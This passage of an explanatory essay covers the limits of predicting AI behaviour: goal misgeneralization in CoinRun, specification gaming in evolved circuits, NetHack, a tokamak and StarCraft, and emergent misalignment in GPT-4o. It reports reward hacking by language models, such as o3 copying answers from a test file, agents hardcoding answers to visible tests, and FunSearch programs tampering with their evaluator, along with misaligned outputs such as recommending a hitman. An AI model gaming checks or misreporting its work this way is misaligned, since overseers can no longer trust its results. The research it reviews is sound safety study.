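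Even when the argument applies, we can use it to predict what an agent will want but not how the agent will get it. Someone might correctly expect a superintelligence to seek money without knowing whether it would trade shares, start a company or rob a bank.

### Does greater capability demand more exact predictions?

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* also argues that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, becomes harder as systems become more capable. A trained system will probably pursue a proxy that is close to what people want but not identical. The difference may not matter if the system is too weak to pursue the proxy very far, but a strong system can pursue it to an extreme, so people need to know its goal more exactly. The essay adds that the goal itself becomes harder to predict, because it depends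 on the system's increasingly good model of the world.

A small calculation shows how a proxy goal can go wrong as an AI system becomes more capable. A town has a budget of 10 units for roads and clinics, and the real benefit to residents is √roads + √clinics. It starts with 2 units for roads and 8 for clinics, which gives a benefit of 4.24. An AI system has learned to pursue only road funding. If it can move only 3 units from clinics to roads, each gets 5 units and the benefit rises to 4.47, so people watching would think its goal was fine. If it can move all 8 units, the clinics close and the benefit falls to 3.16.

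So more capability can turn a harmless mistake into a harmful one. But this doesn't always mean that people need a more exact prediction. Suppose the system's goal did include clinics, but gave √clinics only nine-tenths of its proper weight. With complete control of the budget, the system would spend 5.5 units on roads and 4.5 on clinics, and residents would lose about a tenth of one per cent of the best possible benefit. In this example, including everything important in the goal matters much more than getting the weights exactly right. With a different formula, a slight error could still send the whole budget to just one of the two, so nobody can assume that small mistakes are safe.

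The claim that goals become harder to predict is less convincing. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward a system can expect from a given situation, and this estimate does depend on what the system knows. A beginner will find a chess master's judgement of a difficult position harder to predict than another beginner's. But the master's goal is to win, and her extra knowledge of chess doesn't make that goal harder to predict. The essay treats the value function and the goal as nearly the same thing, so it shows that the judgements of capable systems will be hard to predict, but not that their goals will be. It also allows that good approximations may be possible.

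Greater capability could also make a system's goals harder to discover because, according to the essay, the system may become clever enough to get past the tests people use to examine it. People might be able to correct a system's goal repeatedly instead of predicting it perfectly the first time, but only if the system lets them. Many researchers hope that future AI systems will help solve these problems as they arise, but according to the essay, nobody knows whether the difficulty of alignment or AI's ability to help with it will grow faster.

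## A medical AI whose next decision cannot be inferred from its past ones

Vinge's principle and Yampolskiy's proof concern systems more intelligent than their observers, but prediction can also fail for a simple system with only two options. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, describes a medical AI whose observers know its goal and have a complete record of its decisions and their results. The observers still can't tell which treatment it will prescribe when a single circumstance changes. This result applies to one particular system, whereas Rice's theorem concerns all programs at once.

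Bellot and his colleagues assume that the agent behaves as if it had an internal model of cause and effect and chose whatever this model rates best. They don't claim that it literally contains such a model. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision in the setting where it learned. Observers see the agent's decisions and what happens afterwards, but not the model.

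### Five types of patient

The AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Patients belong to five equally common types, which differ in things nobody records, such as fitness. Types 1 and 4 have normal blood pressure, and the rest have high blood pressure. While learning, the AI tried both treatments on many patients, and observers noted each patient's blood pressure and whether the patient recovered.

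Doctors now want to use the AI for people who also take a drug that gives everyone normal blood pressure. The table shows two internal models, A and B, that the AI might have. Each pair of answers indicates whether a patient recovers with treatment 0 and with treatment 1, in that order.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Without the drug, models A and B | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
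|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | High | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | High | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | Normal | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | High | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the drug, the two models agree about every type, so no amount of data from the original patients could show which one the AI has. With the drug, an AI with model A would prescribe treatment 1, because it expects 80 per cent of patients to recover with that treatment and 20 per cent with treatment 0. An AI with model B would prescribe treatment 0, because it expects 80 per cent to recover with that treatment and 40 per cent with treatment 1.

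The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen these patients with normal blood pressure. An observer might reasonably extrapolate from types 1 and 4, who all recover with treatment 1, while only half recover with treatment 0. But the extrapolation could be wrong, because people whose blood pressure is normal without a drug may be fitter than people who need one.

In the example, model A is correct. An AI with model B would therefore switch to treatment 0 and cure 20 per cent of patients instead of 80. It would do this even though it had the right goal and had perfectly learned the effects of both treatments on its original patients.

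### When observers can rule out a decision

Bellot and his colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one decision, because every model that fits the record gives some other decision a higher value. The agent is strongly predictable if they can rule out all decisions but one. With two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent. With a hundred possible doses, weak predictability might be enough for safety if observers could rule out the lethal doses.

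Their first theorem covers changes that fix something at a known value, as the drug does. In such cases, observers can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative would do better even on the least favourable assumptions about everything they haven't seen.

Observers can rule out treatment 0 only if the worst-case recovery rate for treatment 1 is higher than the best-case rate for treatment 0. Forty per cent of the original patients had normal blood pressure, and all of them recovered with treatment 1. At worst, none of the other 60 per cent would recover with it once they took the drug, so its lowest possible rate is 0.4. Treatment 0 cured half of the patients with normal blood pressure, or 0.2 of the total. At best it would cure all the others, so its highest possible rate is 0.8. The difference, 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, is below zero, so treatment 0 remains possible. The same calculation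 for ruling out treatment 1 gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so treatment 1 remains possible too.

The full inequality also allows for what the AI knows about a patient, such as their age. For ruling out treatment 0 in favour of treatment 1, it is:

E₁ · P₁(c, z) / (P₁(c, z) + 1 − P₁(z)) − (E₀ · P₀(c, z) + 1 − P₀(z)) / (P₀(c, z) + 1 − P₀(z)) > 0

Here z is the value that the change fixes (normal blood pressure) and c is the information the AI has about the patient. P₁ and P₀ are probabilities in the original setting under treatments 1 and 0. E₁ and E₀ are the average results of those treatments, on a scale from 0 to 1, among patients with both c and z. If the AI has no information about the patient, both denominators equal 1 and the inequality reduces to the calculation above.

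The term 1 − P(z) is the share of past cases that were unlike the new situation, so the more common the new situation already was, the less observers have to guess. If 80 per cent of the original patients had normal blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, treatment 1 would cure at least 80 per cent of people on the drug and treatment 0 at most 60 per cent, so observers could rule out treatment 0. In this example, they can do so whenever more than two-thirds of the original patients had normal blood pressure.

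For a superintelligence, the situations people most want to predict may be almost absent from the record. For example, no AI system has yet been able to prevent everyone on Earth from switching it off. When P(z) is close to zero, the worst case for every decision is close to 0 and the best case is close to 1, so past behaviour rules out almost nothing. The hospital could try the AI on a few patients who take the drug, just as developers test systems before release, but someone would first have to realise that the drug might matter.

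### What other information is worth

Observers can narrow the range by watching the agent in more than one setting. If a change will affect both blood pressure and diet, for instance, records from a clinic that controlled only diet may help. The table shows how much observers can conclude about the medical AI from a single setting under different assumptions. A number above zero in the middle column would rule out treatment 0, and one in the last column would rule out treatment 1.

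| What observers know or assume | Treatment 1 minus treatment 0, at worst | Treatment 0 minus treatment 1, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure, and the AI's model of the original patients is exactly right | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but the model's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the top row, but the AI pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90 per cent of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
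| There is no drug, but the share of patients with the blood pressure of types 1 and 4 rises from 40 to 90 per cent, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something that affects blood pressure will change, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

The result in the bottom row holds for every agent and every record. If people know only that something will change, they can't rule out any decision, however long they have watched the agent.

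The row about a proxy matters most for trained systems. A system that learned a proxy goal is still somewhat predictable, as long as that goal was closely tied to the intended one during training. But if observers can't assume any connection between the two goals, they again can't use the system's past behaviour to rule out any next decision.

Knowledge about causes helps observers predict the AI's next decision. Suppose they knew that, among people of the same age, the treatments work equally well whether blood pressure is normal naturally or because of a drug, and that the AI's model reflected this. They could then extrapolate much more safely from types 1 and 4. Bellot and his colleagues prove that the range becomes narrower.

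### Fairness and harm

Observers may also want to know whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair. On one definition, a treatment is fair to a woman if it would have had the same result had she been a man. Suppose that 70 per cent of women recover with a treatment. The AI's model might imply that anywhere from none to all of the treated women would have recovered as men, so the difference in recovery rates could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always includes zero, so nobody can prove from the AI's behaviour that it regards the treatment as unfair. Nor can anyone prove that it regards the treatment as even roughly fair, because the range is always 1 wide.

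An auditor can still discover a bias like the staffing program's, because it shows in the results. The theorem concerns only what the program's model implies would have happened if people's lives had been different. It also depends on how unfairness and harm are defined. Behaviour does put limits on a narrower kind of unfairness, in which a person's sex affects the result while everything else about them stays fixed. It also limits how much harm an AI can expect a decision to cause, where harm means leaving people worse off than some default decision would have.

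### How realistic the assumptions are

No real system always makes the best choice according to a perfectly accurate model of the setting it learned in. But relaxing these assumptions mostly makes prediction harder, as the table shows for a slightly inaccurate model. An agent that ignores small differences between options is also harder to predict, because observers can rule out a decision only if an alternative is better by a clear margin.

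It is probably safer to assume that a superintelligence has a model of the world than that a chatbot does. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also prove that people can extract this model from the agent's policy, the full account of what it would do. This is consistent with the medical example, because a policy for many different goals contains far more information than the record of an AI that has only ever tried to cure one disease.

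Some other assumptions are more restrictive. The theorems require unlimited data, and they leave out feedback, such as when an AI's prescriptions make a disease resistant to treatment. They also don't cover an AI that refuses to take harmful actions however large the expected benefit, which might be easier to predict in that respect.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers had already built agents whose training record was ambiguous in a similar way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the agent that ran past the coin. It played CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

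When the researchers moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level, where it had always been in training, the agent generally ignored it but still got past the enemies and obstacles. It had kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than losing the skill, because an agent that had forgotten how to jump could cause only accidents.

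The medical AI's observers know its goal but not what it predicts will happen. The CoinRun agent's goal was itself uncertain, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. Both changes added levels on which the two goals led to different behaviour. Such levels were easy to make for a coin, but for a more complicated task, developers would have to guess which unintended goals a system might learn.

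*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows why a few such levels may not always be enough. Ordinary training aims for a high average reward. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1 per cent of the reward, so training does little to change its behaviour. The paper proposes training the agent to reduce its largest expected shortfall from the best possible result, so that failures on rare levels still matter even when they barely lower the average. It proves that this approach prevents the failure in the kind of situation it studies, though training must still include some levels that separate the two goals.

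### Predicting goals from training

Knowing how developers trained an agent can also help people predict what it will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents learned one goal, while others learned one and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first.

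Training had not determined which object the agents should choose in most of these pairs, but their choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour, and agents that had learned two goals kept some preference for the earlier one.

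Brown and Young also predicted the choices from the training history alone. They simulated how a small number of quantities, representing what the agent values, would change as it learned. The method did well even on kinds of training history it had not been fitted to. This doesn't conflict with the theorem about the medical AI, because Brown and Young had information beyond each agent's own past behaviour. They knew how each agent had learned and had watched many similar agents in the new mazes.

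It is unclear how far such regularities apply to other systems. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, favouring colour over shape, unlike most of Brown and Young's agents. Forecasters can train hundreds of small agents to find out which tendency a particular design has, but they could not safely do this with superintelligences.

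### Asking the AI or looking inside it

The hospital could ask the medical AI which treatment it would prescribe to someone on the drug. Bellot and his colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis and note that a system may not do what it says it will. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

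Their example is an AI that answers questions about weather reports. Developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall against measurements in the reports, but nobody has measured whether the sun was shining. An honest AI would say what it believes about the sunshine, while another might say whatever its developers would judge to be true. Both give the same answers whenever the developers can check, so correct feedback rewards them equally. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce the dishonest AI, or how likely that is.

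Looking inside the system could in principle distinguish model A from model B, which differ even though they produce the same record. If researchers could find what the medical AI expects for a patient of type 3 on the drug, they would know a good deal more about what it will prescribe. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did something similar with hundreds of small neural networks. They trained the networks on artificial tasks that several rules could solve perfectly. Using only familiar data, they then examined attention patterns, which show what parts of the input a network draws on, and successfully predicted from them which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar data.

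*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) applies a related method to language models. Researchers identify the internal process a model uses when it solves a familiar task correctly. They then check whether the model uses the same process on an unfamiliar input, and if it does, they expect the answer to be right. This could help users spot doubtful answers, but it requires the unfamiliar input, so nobody can use it to predict years ahead what the model will do.

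Inspection can also mislead. When Li and colleagues disabled some of the patterns that had predicted a rule, they found that those patterns had been suppressing the rule rather than producing it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI training, warns that explanations can create an illusion of understanding if researchers check them only on the kind of data that suggested them. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), detecting when a model will fail to generalise is still very difficult with current methods.

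The CoinRun agent shows how an inspection can go wrong. It had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Anyone who had examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

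## Learning systems that surprised their makers

The CoinRun agent went wrong even though its makers had rewarded exactly what they wanted. In other experiments, the reward or the rules of the task were flawed, and researchers noticed the flaw only when a system exploited it.

For a long time, researchers mostly told each other stories about systems that surprised them but didn't publish them, because they fixed the mistake and moved on. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, was apparently the first collection. It concerns programs that imitate evolution by making altered copies of whichever candidates score best. In a famous 1994 experiment, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that walked fast, and scored them by how quickly their centre of mass moved sideways. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over.

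In August 2026 Dharna and colleagues published a successor, *AI Finds A Way*, which covers many more kinds of AI. It contains 26 accounts from the work of more than 100 researchers, including the one about Move 37. Sixteen are new, and the rest come from papers, blog posts and interviews. The team appealed for accounts on social media and among colleagues, and wrote to people who seemed likely to have one.

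### An experiment that passed its designer's limit

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. The program combined simulated lasers, beam splitters and other laboratory equipment at random, then calculated what each arrangement would produce. When an arrangement gave a useful kind of entanglement, the program saved it as a part it could use in later designs.

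Krenn let the program use two crystals and expected each to produce one pair of photons. In his explanation, both photons in a pair always share one of three colours, so two pairs can have at most 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. A week later, the program had found an arrangement with ten.

The program had arranged the light paths so that all four photons came from either the first crystal or the second, with both possibilities existing at once, as quantum mechanics allows. This made the photons' crystal of origin one more property that could be entangled. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he hadn't known about and that nobody had applied to this kind of entanglement.

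The limit of nine depended on the assumption that each crystal would make one pair, which Krenn had never written into the program. Breaking this assumption did no harm because the program still had to obey the laws of physics that he had written in. The result also led his group to find a connection between quantum experiments and the mathematics of networks, and several laboratories have since observed effects that this connection predicts.

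### A radio, a hallucination and a strained reactor

In 2002, the researchers Bird and Layzell had a less welcome surprise when they tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that turns a steady supply of power into a regular wave. They wanted 25,000 waves a second. They left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency, to force an unusual design. They scored each circuit on whether it produced any signal, how close it came to the right frequency and how steady the frequency was.

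One circuit scored almost perfectly, but its frequency jumped about when viewed on an oscilloscope. It had become a radio receiver, with the metal tracks on the circuit board working as an aerial, and was amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The score covered only two milliseconds of output, and the signal it picked up was steady for that long. Bird and Layzell had not required circuits to generate their own signal.

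Another account involves NetHack, a 1987 computer game in which players explore a dungeon full of monsters. Researchers wanted an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives at least four levels down, and expected this to require fighting, planning and survival skills. Because the game offers little reward along the way, they used a large language model's assessments of what looks like progress to train a second model, which then rewarded the agent as it played.

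The agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, far more often than earlier agents, without ever going down to look for the Oracle. It stayed on the first level, hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, then killed and ate it. Eating one makes the player's character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. The check relied on what the screen showed, and the researchers hadn't considered that the screen might be wrong.

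The remaining case involved a tokamak, an expensive fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place. Martin Riedmiller and his colleagues trained a neural network to control the coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, rewarding it for keeping the plasma stable. The experiment could have broken the reactor. The physicists in Lausanne had spent years perfecting their own controllers and doubted that a network could match them.

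The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but it did so using coils that engineers had installed for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists were impressed but asked the team never to use that controller again. A human engineer would have known not to use the coils this way, but the reward didn't penalize it and the permitted actions didn't exclude it.

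### Why search finds the gaps

All of these systems searched by generating candidates, scoring them, and keeping or strengthening whatever scored well. People who design a circuit or a reactor controller never consider most of the bad options, so they rarely think to forbid them. A search may try those options and will favour any that score well. This is how specification gaming happens, and it requires no intention to cheat.

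Dharna and colleagues distinguish between a flawed score and a flawed environment, though they admit the boundary is fuzzy. Researchers who trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II encountered both. In one version, the researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemies' shields recover over time, and the agents learned to wait for this and then damage the shields again.

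For example, suppose an enemy has 50 points of shield and 100 of health, and agents earn a reward of one for each point of damage. The table compares this reward with two possible fixes.

| What the agents do | Damage only | Damage, plus 100 for destroying the enemy | Damage, minus any shield recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the enemy at once | 150 | 250 | 150 |
| Break its shield four times | 200 | 200 | 50 |
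| Break its shield ten times | 500 | 500 | 50 |

Under the original reward, the agents earn more reward by breaking the shield four times than by winning. A bonus for winning only delays the problem, since breaking the shield six times would earn 300. Subtracting the recovered shield from the reward removes the problem, because repeating the cycle no longer earns anything.

In other early StarCraft experiments, the researchers rewarded agents only for winning. The scores rose, and training seemed to be going well until somebody watched the agents play. They had learned to leave the area where the training software controlled them. The game's fairly competent built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The reward was sound, but the researchers had left the agents a way to win without learning to fight.

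A more powerful search is also more likely to find a gap. Suppose one candidate in a million exploits a gap and outscores every candidate that doesn't. A search that tries 1,000 candidates at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one, while a search that tries 10 million is almost certain to. Real searches are not random, but something similar may have happened in NetHack. Earlier agents had never found the yellow mold trick, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored the game more thoroughly. So a reward that has worked for years with weaker systems may fail with a stronger one.

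### Keeping the discoveries without the exploits

Dharna and colleagues argue that the same search produces both discoveries and exploits, because it "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole." Their best evidence is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. One task was to find the largest possible set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a straight line. With help from researchers, FunSearch produced the biggest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on the size of the largest such set.

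FunSearch also produced programs that attacked the evaluator. Some returned the wrong type of number to disrupt the scoring. One located the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. The same loop produced both the discoveries and the cheating programs, without anyone having to change it.

People don't have to accept both. Riedmiller's team took the misused coils out of the network's control and retrained it, and the network then kept the plasma stable without the strain. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested the idea more systematically on language models that use software tools. In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to extract certain identifiers from a large log. It found a file where the test's software kept the answers, and copied them. When Thaman made the file inaccessible, o3 did the work honestly.

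Changes like this reduced the rate of exploits from about 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent, and the models completed no fewer tasks. This is strong evidence that much reward hacking can be removed without reducing useful ability. But Thaman had built the tasks around known kinds of shortcut, whereas Bird and Layzell would have had to anticipate the use of radio waves to prevent it.

Developers could train a model not to cheat by penalising it whenever a monitor catches it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) warns that this may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests that developers instead use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring, then fix them.

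People can also check the result against something the search never had access to. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents a description of a program to write and a set of visible tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. They then ran hidden tests that combined the features. Their measure of reward hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = s(visible) − s(hidden)

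Anthropic's Claude Code had a pass rate about 45 percentage points higher on visible tests than on hidden ones. In one extreme case, an agent that was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code, produced 2,900 lines that stored the answers to the visible tests. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Some of the gap is probably ordinary failure rather than cheating, because features that work separately can break when combined.

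Independent checks work best in mathematics. Anyone can confirm that no three points in FunSearch's set lie on a line, however strange the program that produced it. People might recognise a bad result from the happiness-maximising machine just as easily, but only after the machine had caused it.

### How often language models do it

The 26 accounts can't show how common such surprises are. Researchers were asked especially for stories of behaviour that people might see as unsafe. Those whose experiments went as expected had no reason to reply, and nobody counted those experiments. Estimating a rate requires running a known number of trials and counting the exploits, which several groups have done with language models since 2025.

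Unlike the older systems, language models can report that a plan goes against the user's intention. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, using the game's points as the reward. The agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets and often catching fire, and scored 20 per cent more than human players on average. It had no information that people wanted it to finish the race. By contrast, after the language model o3 produced a plan to cheat on a programming task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

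The table shows some measured rates of reward hacking. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own report on Mythos. A model receives no reward during a test, so researchers use "reward hacking" here to mean cheating that the model may have learned in training.

| Source | Model and task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
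| METR | Early o3, broad set of software tasks (HCAST) | 0.7% |
| METR | Early o3, machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | Roughly 30% |
| METR | Early o3, one of the RE-Bench problems | 100% |
| Thaman | Claude Sonnet 4.5, multi-step tasks with shortcuts | 0% |
| Thaman | DeepSeek-V3, same tasks | 0.6% |
| Thaman | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, same tasks | 13.9% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | 45%, or 37.5% with an instruction against hacking |
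| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview, same problems | 37.5%, or 20% with the instruction |

A forecaster who knew only o3's rate on the broad set of tasks would have expected it to cheat about once in 140 attempts, but on one RE-Bench problem it cheated every time. METR thinks o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could read the whole scoring program, or because those problems are harder.

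The two DeepSeek models share a basic design and pre-training, but developers trained R1-Zero mainly with reinforcement learning. Its higher rate therefore suggests that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, although other parts of their later training also differed. The exact rates are uncertain because each model did only about 180 tasks, counting those in chains, so 0.6 per cent is probably a single case.

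The wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, though not always as hoped. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task, and o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the work as helping scientists with real research. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication, found cheating in all ten attempts, but the number fell to three when the instruction gave the model more context. Ten attempts are too few to show much, but a change that large suggests that a cheating rate measured with one prompt is not a fixed property of the model.

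Researchers also miss cases. METR compared two ways of detecting reward hacking on the same set of attempts by an older Claude model. It found five cases in total, but only two with both methods, so the true number could well have been higher.

It is unclear whether newer models cheat less. *EvilGenie* (2025), another set of coding tests, found that cheating trended downward among Anthropic's reasoning models, and that Mythos cheated less than Opus 4.6. But METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

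Sol cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure its ability. METR estimated the length of task, in hours of human work, that Sol could complete on 50% of attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. When METR excluded attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust. Forecasts of capability depend on measurements like this, so reward hacking can make those forecasts worse too.

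The most consistent pattern is that models cheat more when honest work is hard. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 problems chosen to be difficult enough to provoke cheating. Nearly every model tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, even though Gui had made sure there was none to find. Such attempts were rare on easy problems. Thaman likewise found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used them more on harder versions. *EvilGenie* could not rule out that Anthropic's models only appeared to improve because their cheating had moved to harder problems.

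Many problems that are hard for current models would be easy for a superintelligence, so it would have less need of shortcuts. But people would probably also give it problems that nobody has solved, such as how to cure a disease or run an economy, and with these they would find it hardest to tell an honest solution from an exploit.

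## Language models trained on insecure code that misbehaved elsewhere

An agent that exploits its scoring misbehaves on the task its developers gave it, so they at least know where to look. In early 2025, researchers found that a language model fine-tuned to do one bad thing could also misbehave on unrelated questions, which they named emergent misalignment. Before releasing the result, they asked other researchers what they would expect, so there is some record of what experts predicted.

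### Six thousand unsafe answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for code and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw. For example, a function for copying a file also gave everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. The assistant never mentioned the flaw, and the researchers removed all comments from the code, so nothing in the data described it as unsafe.

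After this training, the model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80 per cent of new requests, which GPT-4o had rarely done before. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner. About a fifth of its answers were not as friendly as GPT-4o's usually are. For example, it suggested that a bored user take expired medicine to feel woozy, and that someone tired of their husband hire a hitman. It also wrote that AI should enslave humans.

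A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. The researchers left out incoherent answers and counted those scoring below 30 as misaligned. The table combines their results with figures from an interview with Owain Evans, who supervised the work, on the podcast AXRP (2025).

| Model | Fine-tuning | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
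| GPT-4o | None | Eight selected | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Secure code | Open-ended | About 1–2% at most |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Eight selected | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 48 fixed in advance | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Eight selected | About 50% |

The 6 per cent figure better indicates how often the model would misbehave on questions in general, because the eight selected questions were ones that brought out the behaviour. But even 6 per cent is a large increase for a model that had previously given practically no such answers in thousands of attempts. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer model, and nearly absent in weaker models.

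### What the comparison groups ruled out

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of GPT-4o to find out which part of the training mattered. They trained one group on nearly the same requests, but with secure code as the answers, and its behavior hardly changed. So training on code was not enough to cause the effect.

Another group of models was trained on the same insecure code, but in their examples the user had asked for it, for instance to show to a computer security class. These models did not become misaligned in the same way either. Since the code was identical, the cause had to involve the situation in which the assistant provided it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the intent the answers seem to reveal, because an assistant that slips flawed code to a beginner is acting maliciously, while one that gives it to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful.

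The remaining group were jailbroken models, meaning they had learned to comply with dangerous requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. They rarely gave harmful answers to innocent questions, and the insecure-code models still usually refused to help build a bomb, so removing a model's refusals is different from making it malicious.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on lists of numbers that often included ones with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Although the numbers themselves are harmless, these models also gave misaligned answers, mainly when the question's format resembled the training data. Models trained on ordinary numbers gave almost no misaligned answers.

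### What researchers guessed beforehand

Evans's group found the effect by accident. They had fine-tuned models on insecure code to study whether a model can describe its own learned behaviour, and then noticed that these models were misaligned. Before publishing, they asked AI and safety researchers to predict the result, and the respondents did not expect it. Evans explained in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the group did not tell respondents it already had a surprising result.

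Hiding the result mattered because people guess differently when they know that something surprising happened. Evans called the exercise "a little survey", so it can't show what the whole field believed, but it directly tested expert prediction, and the experts failed. Betley and colleagues write in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that they know of nobody who predicted this kind of behaviour. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, calls the survey's outcome a sign of an alarming gap in people's understanding.

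Once the result was public, some people said they had expected it. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the findings, argues that most of them described their earlier views inaccurately. The survey makes such claims easier to doubt, though it can't rule out that some people did expect the effect.

Similar doubts arose during peer review. *Nature* published the reports under the heading *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. One referee found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humanity very surprising. Another first called it "an unexpected generalisation effect", but wrote in a second report that it wasn't surprising, because earlier work had found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses requests. Betley and colleagues replied that the earlier work was about refusals, and that their jailbroken models behaved quite differently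 from the ones trained on insecure code. Their reply is convincing, because losing the ability to refuse doesn't explain why a model would recommend a hitman to someone who had asked for nothing harmful.

Most AI researchers in the 2023 survey expected that some future systems would often surprise people. They were right, but their prediction gave nobody a reason to ask a model trained on insecure code an unrelated question, such as whom it would invite to dinner.

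### A character the model could already imitate

The leading explanation is that a language model can imitate many characters after pre-training, including cruel and dishonest ones. When it later works as a chatbot, it produces the words of one particular character, a helpful assistant. Evans described to AXRP how fine-tuning on insecure code might change that character:

1. At first, the model gives a low probability to the unsafe answer, because a helpful assistant would not write it.
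2. Training adjusts the weights to make the unsafe answer more probable.
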